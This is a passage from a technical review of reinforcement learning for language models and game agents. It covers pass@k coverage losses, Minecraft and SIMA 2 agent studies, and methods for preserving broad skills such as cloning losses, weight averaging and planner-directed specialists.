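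Other replies concern the length of RL training and the choice of problems. Cheng and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), which reported wider coverage after prolonged training. But *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during ordinary RL, but that losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains as training continued. Restricting RL to the hardest problems raised coverage above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond its limit and then applied RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256, though much of the improvement may have come from the teacher.

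*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the original model rarely solves. RL can settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled the right one. In the example above, there is a 72% chance that all eight attempts at problem B fail. GRPO then gets no training signal from B, but training on other problems can still make the model less likely to use the approach that solves B.

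### Gains and losses in the same model

In the most detailed results from late 2026, RL added some abilities and removed others. Cheng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at each problem with three models: the original Qwen model, a version trained on mathematics, and a version trained on the same mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems. Each table cell gives the three models' results in that order. BoxNet is a planning task about moving boxes.

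| Benchmark | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@1,024 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 / 33.5 / 44.4 | 90.0 / 83.3 / 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 / 24.0 / 31.2 | 76.7 / 83.3 / 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 / 25.8 / 31.6 | 63.1 / 63.7 / 60.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 / 9.9 / 11.2 | 34.0 / 51.0 / 67.0 |

Broader training data increased coverage further on three of the four benchmarks but reduced it on the fourth, competitive programming, even though the extra data were coding problems.

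The fall on AIME 2024 after mathematics training could easily be chance. It comes from two of the 30 questions, one of which the original model had answered correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once.

Individual problems provide stronger evidence. On one BoxNet problem, the Gemma model failed all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded in 749 afterwards. It may have had a tiny chance of success before, but in practice RL turned a problem it could not solve into one it usually solved. On one programming problem, the original Qwen model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after RL on mathematics and code it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. RL can therefore cause losses even on problems that a model often solved before.

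Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods Qwen used on 240 questions before and after mathematics training. Across 16 answers per question, the average number of distinct methods fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16, though more samples from the original model might have included those methods. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, a sceptical paper from November 2026, found that RL changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning.

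Yue and colleagues had suggested that RL might do more when a model interacts with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained copies of one model on the same 200 questions, using either RL or SFT on expert examples, then counted how many of 100 new questions of each kind each copy could answer at least once in 64 attempts.

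| Questions | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extends what an agent can do when it has to chain searches together. The gain over the original model is weak evidence for this, because the RL agent solved five questions that the original couldn't and failed one that the original could solve, a split that chance could easily produce. The comparison with SFT is more convincing, because on the chained searches the RL agent solved nine questions that the SFT agent couldn't and failed only one that the SFT agent could solve.

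Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that RL agents kept their lead over the original models as the number of attempts grew, on four interactive benchmarks (*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*). The gain came mainly from recovering after mistakes. In identical situations, the RL model chose a better next action than the original model only 47% of the time on a coding task and 43% in a grid game. After the researchers inserted an error, it chose the better action 67% and 66% of the time. The advantage therefore depended on having enough turns to recover. It shrank when turns were tightly limited, and on some tasks the original model did better.

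## How can an agent be trained on reward and stay broad?

Developers can try to keep a reward-trained agent broad by rewarding it on many tasks, or by using a narrow reward and protecting the skills that the reward doesn't cover. Agents trained on many tasks have improved at tasks they never practised. There is much less evidence that either approach preserves skills unrelated to the training tasks.

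### A hundred thousand tasks in Minecraft

Rewarding many tasks takes a lot of work if people have to design each one. Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, avoided this by having a program generate about 100,000 Minecraft tasks. In each task, the agent must approach a particular target, break it, interact with it, hunt it at close range or shoot it with a bow. The program works as follows:

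1. It picks a random world and location and places blocks or animals there.
2. It moves the player to a random viewpoint, takes a picture and chooses a target that is visible in it.
3. An image model outlines the target. The goal given to the agent is the picture, the outline and the type of interaction.
4. It moves the player to a starting point some distance away and supplies any equipment needed, such as a bow and 64 arrows. The agent earns a reward only if it succeeds.

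A picture identifies the target more precisely than a phrase like "hunt the sheep", and the landmarks in it help the agent search when the target is out of sight. When the researchers applied the same kind of RL to STEVE-1, which takes written instructions, its success rate stayed near zero. They attribute this to the limits of language, but the two agents had also been pretrained differently, and RL has little to reinforce in an agent that almost never succeeds.

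The picture-guided agent began as a clone of recorded human play. RL raised its average success rate from 7% to 28%, and its success rate in archery from less than 1% to 28%. The recordings included archery, so the clone may have had a latent ability that it almost never showed. Baker and colleagues suspected the same of smelting in their own clone.

The training settings closely resemble those of the diamond run:

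| | Diamond agent | Picture-guided agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded behaviour | One chain of items | Five skills in about 100,000 tasks |
| Goal input | None | A picture with the target outlined |
| Network size | 248 million parameters | About 300 million |
| Initial KL penalty weight | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Decay factor | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Order of the penalty | KL(old, new) | KL(new, old) |
| Iterations | About 4,000 | 4,000 |
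| Frames of play (estimated) | 17 billion | 130 to 260 million |

I estimate that the picture-guided agent trained on less than 2% as many frames as the diamond agent, based on its three days of training and the two collection speeds that Cai and colleagues give, 500 and 1,000 frames per second. Any difference in breadth between the two agents could therefore come from the amount of training as well as the variety of tasks.

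The KL penalty mattered here too. Without it, performance fluctuated and then collapsed late in training. Agents that started without pretraining failed altogether.

Mixing easy and hard tasks also helped. For block breaking, the researchers trained one agent only on targets 60 blocks away and another on an equal mixture of targets 20, 40 and 60 blocks away. The agent trained on the mixture improved more, although only a third of its tasks were hard. It presumably succeeded often enough on the nearby targets to learn something it could use on the distant ones.

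Some of the improvement carried over to worlds the agent had not trained in. With a simple translation of its controls and no further training, it became better at collecting fruit in DeepMind Lab, a 3D research environment, and at a rescue task in a more realistic simulator. It also drove a small robot car, which reached a yellow ball hidden by a cardboard box in 8 of 12 attempts, against 3 of 12 for the clone. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The car often failed when it had to travel further.

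There is limited evidence on whether the agent kept its old skills. The clone had also learned to predict where the target was and whether it was visible. These predictions stayed almost as accurate on the original data, even though RL gave no feedback on them. The pretrained model may have skills such as blocking attacks with a shield or climbing by placing blocks underfoot, but no reward encouraged them and the agent rarely used them after RL. Cai and colleagues did not measure whether it had used them more often before. Even a hundred thousand tasks can leave most of Minecraft unrewarded if they all involve the same five skills.

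### Giving each task a label

Dreamer 4, the diamond agent that practised inside a learned model of the game, uses a simpler kind of goal. Hafner and colleagues give it a label for the current task, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position assigned to that task. The agent's choice of actions, predicted rewards and estimates of future reward all depend on this label.

Half of the agent's training sequences came from anywhere in the 2,500 hours of recorded play, and the other half showed a player completing one of the labelled tasks. This gave the agent more examples of success while keeping ordinary play in the data. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field that has since been revised, the model of the game is accurate enough to train a policy without further real play, but it generates simulated play more slowly than earlier Dreamer models.

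Like a written instruction, a label lets RL change the agent's behaviour on one task with little effect on others. The other tasks can still be affected because all the tasks share a network, though Dreamer 4 also keeps most of that network frozen during RL.

A fixed set of labels cannot describe a new task. Cai and colleagues argue that such labels also hinder transfer because they don't show how tasks are related. Hafner and colleagues note that text could easily replace the labels. They tested Dreamer 4 on the steps towards obtaining a diamond. This test can show whether the agent learned those steps, but not whether it stayed good at fighting, farming or building.

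### From 30 training tasks to 800

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far RL on a small set of tasks carries over to others. Their agent, CrossHA, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that plays Minecraft from written instructions. At each step it chooses among three levels of action:

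- A raw action is a key press, click or mouse movement.
- A motion action is a general movement, such as walking forward.
- A grounding action names an object and its position on the screen.

CrossHA first learned all three levels by cloning. A round of single-step RL then rewarded it whenever its choice translated into the same raw action the demonstrator had taken. This stage was still a kind of imitation, but the model was free to choose the level. In the last stage, the model attempted whole tasks and earned a reward for success, minus a penalty for the amount of text it produced. The 30 training tasks were split equally between mining, fighting and crafting.

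The researchers compared CrossHA with agents that used only one level of action and had also been through RL. These are their success rates:

| Agent | Trained tasks | New mining tasks | New fighting tasks | New crafting tasks | All new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw actions only | 70.1% | 28.9% | 28.4% | 69.8% | 42.4% |
| Grounding only | 52.6% | 27.2% | 33.9% | 57.2% | 39.4% |
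| Motion only | 61.9% | 41.5% | 26.8% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| CrossHA without single-step RL | 54.5% | 39.0% | 22.2% | 58.0% | 39.7% |
| CrossHA | 68.8% | 40.0% | 28.4% | 78.8% | 49.1% |

CrossHA did best on new tasks overall, mainly because of crafting tasks, which have a lot in common. The agent always begins by opening the recipe book and showing only the items it can make, then selects one and moves it to the inventory. Training on ten crafting tasks can therefore teach the agent most of what it needs for hundreds of others.

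The new tasks all belong to the three trained categories, so they test transfer within a category. They do not show what happened to the agent's ability to build a house or find a village.

He and colleagues describe the gains from RL as consistent, but their figures include an apparent exception. The grounding agent succeeded in 37.1% of mining tasks after cloning, but in 27.2% of new mining tasks after RL, even though ten of its training tasks involved mining. Its success rate in crafting rose from 6.7% to 57.2%. The two versions may have had different cloning data, so RL may not explain the whole change. Still, rewarding a category of tasks does not guarantee that the agent will improve at it.

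The study also reports the share of tasks each agent completed at least once. CrossHA completed 58.7%, fewer than JARVIS-VLA (63.8%) or the cloned agent OpenHA (62.8%), although its average success rate was far higher than theirs. This resembles the fall in coverage some researchers have found in language models after RL. However, the figures for CrossHA are unreliable. Its average success rate for crafting is listed as 78.8%, but the share of crafting tasks it solved at least once is listed as only 72.7%. Both cannot be true of the same runs, because the average success rate cannot exceed the share of tasks solved at least once.

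### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained one agent, SIMA 2, in ten virtual worlds, including seven commercial games. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models, that sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse.

The developers first used SFT on recordings of people playing and a smaller set of examples to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. They also mixed in Gemini's original training data, which they found crucial for keeping its general abilities. They then used RL on tasks whose outcomes a program could check. Human participants suggested most of these tasks after exploring around random points in the games, and the developers removed any that a person could not finish in time.

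The developers tested SIMA 2 in two games that they had left out of its game training: Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game released in early access in 2024. For Minecraft, they chose 50 tasks from the earlier MineDojo benchmark and ran each from 15 starting points. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10 percentage points in both games. It succeeded at least once on 26 of the 50 Minecraft tasks, while SIMA 1 did so on only two.

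These tests are hard even for people. On their first attempts, players with general gaming experience who had never played the game succeeded in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks.

These gains cannot all be credited to RL. SIMA 1 learned language from game annotations alone, whereas SIMA 2 started with Gemini's knowledge of language and the world, which probably includes much about Minecraft. SIMA 2 also trained on new data and learned to reason. The published results include no game scores for SIMA 2 after SFT but before RL, so they do not show how much each stage contributed.

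The strong base model was not sufficient either, and SFT and RL together clearly added something it lacked. Without any training on game actions, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%.

The developers did separate the stages when they tested general abilities. These are the changes from the original Gemini model's scores, as percentages of those scores:

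| Test | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The model lost a quarter of its mathematics score, so the SIMA Team understates the losses by calling them minor. Most of the damage came from SFT, even with the original training data mixed in. After RL, programming and science scores fell further, while mathematics partly recovered. On average, the model kept about 85% of its original scores after SFT and 86% after RL. This fits the finding that RL tends to cause less forgetting than SFT, but the two stages taught different things and RL started from a model that SFT had already altered.

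A later experiment offers better evidence of what learning from reward can add. In the game ASKA, a Gemini model scored SIMA 2's attempts from 0 to 100, and the developers trained the agent further on those attempts and their scores. At first, the agent reached 50, the threshold for success, on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. The same Gemini model scored both the training attempts and the final results, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly.

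The developers also asked a second Gemini model to invent tasks, concentrating on skills where the agent was weak. With a person giving it instructions, the resulting agent got far enough in ASKA to build a shelter within an hour. In another test, it practised in computer-generated city scenes and then improved on most navigation tasks in natural scenes it had not practised in. None of these tests shows whether it stayed as good at the original ten worlds.

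### One task, many starting points

Variety within a single task also matters. Zheng and colleagues used PPO to train agents to hunt sheep in Minecraft, varying the agent's equipment, the landscape, the animals nearby, the number of sheep and the distance to them. One agent's training episodes began from only 100 combinations of these conditions, while other agents used larger sets of up to 10 million. Each agent trained for 25 million steps, which took about 50 hours on three GPUs.

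The researchers then tested the agents on conditions from the full range. Agents trained on small sets of starting states did well in training and much worse in the test. As the sets grew, training scores fell and test scores rose, until the gap closed at around 10 million states. An agent can therefore overfit even when its reward describes exactly what the developer wants.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that an agent may need to see as many as 10 million states, but their agents could not have started from nearly that many. If each hunt lasts 30 seconds, or 600 steps, 25 million steps allow only about 42,000 hunts. An agent with 100 starting states would repeat each one about 420 times, whereas an agent with 10 million would almost never see the same one twice. The result is better evidence for avoiding repetition than for any particular number of states.

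Even with more variety, the agent failed to look around for the sheep when they started behind it, and often went after something else. Beyond a certain point, adding more starting states also stopped improving the test score.

The diamond agent's episodes varied in landscape but always began with no items, which may be why it did poorly when MCU supplied an iron pickaxe. Varying the inventory and starting place between episodes would be an easy way to make a diamond reward cover more situations.

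### Mixing demonstrations into RL

When the reward has to stay narrow, developers can keep cloning while RL is under way. The combined loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{RL}(\theta) + \beta\,L_{BC}(\theta)$$

where β sets how much weight the demonstrations get. At each update, the agent learns from its own recent attempts and from a batch of demonstrations.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on the robot task that Liu and colleagues used, in which OpenVLA puts an object on a plate. They first trained a clone on 2,000 demonstrations, then trained new copies of the starting model with PPO, adding either a cloning loss on the demonstrations or a KL(old, new) penalty for departing from the clone. The added term kept its full weight for the first 100,000 steps of robot practice and faded to zero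 by step 300,000.

| Training | Steps of robot practice | Success, conditions as in training | Success, all changed conditions | Success, changes in execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning only | None | 82% | 62% | 46% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% | 67% |
| PPO starting from the clone | 1 million | 87% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO with a cloning loss | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% | 79% |
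| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% | 82% |

With the KL penalty, the robot matched ordinary PPO after half as much practice. The cloning loss did nearly as well. Both methods require demonstrations and extra computation at each update while the added term is active. For the KL penalty, the extra computation comes from running the clone alongside the robot being trained.

Starting PPO from the finished clone worked less well, especially when the robot or object started in a new position or the object moved. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a model that closely fits the demonstrations is harder for RL to change.

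The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers trained only one or two models with each method. When they reduced the initial weight of the KL penalty from 0.6 to 0.1, success under changed conditions fell from 77% to 52%, below the 64% for PPO with no penalty. It is hard to see why a weak penalty would do more harm than none, so results may vary widely between training runs.

The study tests whether the robot can do its new task under altered conditions, not whether it can still do older tasks. Its demonstrations cover only the new task and stop influencing training less than a third of the way through. To protect breadth, the demonstrations would have to include the old skills and influence training until the end. Shi and colleagues come closer to this by keeping a cloning loss on real demonstrations throughout RL.

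In Minecraft, a developer could train on the diamond reward while continuing to clone the original web videos. The agent would then still practise hunting sheep, even if it never met one in its own play. But without instructions, it would face conflicting training at the start of each world, where the videos show people doing many things and the reward favours going to trees. If the demonstrations come from the old policy, the average cloning loss equals KL(old, new) plus a constant. As in the earlier tree example, the agent would therefore seldom explore or hunt at a low β. Giving the agent a goal as input could remove most of this conflict.

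### Averaging old and new weights

Another option is to let RL change the model and then undo part of the change. The developer keeps the weights from before and after tuning and combines them:

$$\theta_{mix} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{old} + \alpha\,\theta_{new}$$

At α = 0 the result is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the tuned one. The developer tries several values in between, tests each on the target task and on a broad suite, and picks the best compromise. Most of the work is in testing, since the method needs no further training or demonstrations. The final agent is no larger or slower than the original. Both networks must have the same structure, and one should be fine-tuned from the other, because otherwise the same weight may have unrelated functions in each.

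Averaging two agents' weights does not simply average their skills. In the version of Wołczyk and colleagues' apple game that causes forgetting, the pretrained agent is good only at the walk home and the tuned agent only at the outward walk. An agent with the average of their weights goes the correct way about half the time in each direction, which is much better than either original agent does on its weaker task and much worse than it does on its stronger one.

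A larger network has more room to keep skills separate, but the averaged network could also be worse than both originals at a task they can both do. None of the agent studies discussed here measures the gain from averaging. The early-game clone and the diamond agent would be convenient to test because they are the same size and one was fine-tuned from the other. Running a few mixtures of them on MCU would show whether any keep most of the ability to make an iron pickaxe while recovering the lost exploration and combat scores.

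### Separate specialists under a planner

A developer can also avoid the trade-off by leaving the original model unchanged and tuning a separate copy for each kind of task, so that tuning one copy cannot make the others forget anything. A planner, often a language model, decides which copy should act. It chooses a specialist based on the request and the current situation, and chooses again when that specialist finishes or gets stuck.

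Based on MCU's scores, a planner that used the diamond agent for crafting, building and compositional tasks and the early-game clone for everything else would average about 0.40 over the 35 tasks, compared with 0.353 for the clone alone. This rough estimate is optimistic because it uses the same scores to choose the specialists and to evaluate the choice, and because a real planner would make mistakes.

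The CrossHA results allow a similar calculation. Suppose a planner sent mining tasks to the motion agent, fighting to the grounding agent and crafting to the raw-action agent. These three specialists would average 48.4% on new tasks, compared with 49.1% for CrossHA, and 74.5% on the trained tasks, compared with 68.8%. CrossHA, a single model that learns to switch, therefore had little or no advantage over an ideal choice among specialists, but it needed only one network and made the choice itself.

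Specialists take more resources to train and store, although using a LoRA correction for each speciality reduces this, and switching the correction off restores the original model exactly. He and colleagues warn that systems built from separate parts often need complex, brittle rules for moving between them. A specialist may also take over in a situation that never came up in its training. For example, if a planner collected an iron pickaxe and then handed control to OpenAI's diamond agent, the agent would start in much the same situation as the one in which it did badly on MCU.

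The SIMA Team tested part of this arrangement by using Gemini Pro to direct SIMA 2. At intervals, Gemini Pro processes the recent video, writes an instruction for SIMA 2, and writes a summary to use next time. The pair built a campfire by following a diagram, obeyed a request to do the opposite of each later instruction, and identified an object by exploring and asking questions. These are single demonstrations without success rates. They show that a planner can direct one general agent, but they don't test how well it can choose among specialists.

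### One reward against many

None of these studies compares one reward with many while keeping everything else the same. Cai and colleagues trained on five skills together but did not train a matching agent on archery alone. The study by He and colleagues varied the levels of action and kept the 30 tasks fixed. SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in almost every respect. The sheep-hunting experiment comes closest, since each agent had the same number of training steps. However, it varied the starting conditions of one task rather than the number of tasks.

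A controlled test would start with several copies of one behaviour-cloned model that accepts goals. Some copies would train on a single task and others on a hundred tasks from different parts of the game. All would train for the same number of steps, with the same KL penalty and equally varied starting conditions. Before and after training, the researchers would test every copy on the rewarded tasks and on a broad set of tasks for which no copy was rewarded. They would also run each copy without a goal to see how its default behaviour had changed.

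With equal computing power, each of the hundred tasks would get only a hundredth of the practice that the single task received, so the broadly trained copies might forget less simply because they had learned less. To rule this out, the researchers could save each copy at regular intervals and compare saved versions that had moved equally far from the clone, measured by KL divergence on the same recorded play. If the broadly trained copies still kept more of their unrewarded skills, the variety of tasks would be the likely cause.

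Such a test is feasible. Cai and colleagues' task generator can already restrict training to one skill or mix several, though it would need more kinds of task to cover the wider game. Their runs took about three days each on 14 GPUs, so five runs with one task and five with many would take about a month on the same equipment.
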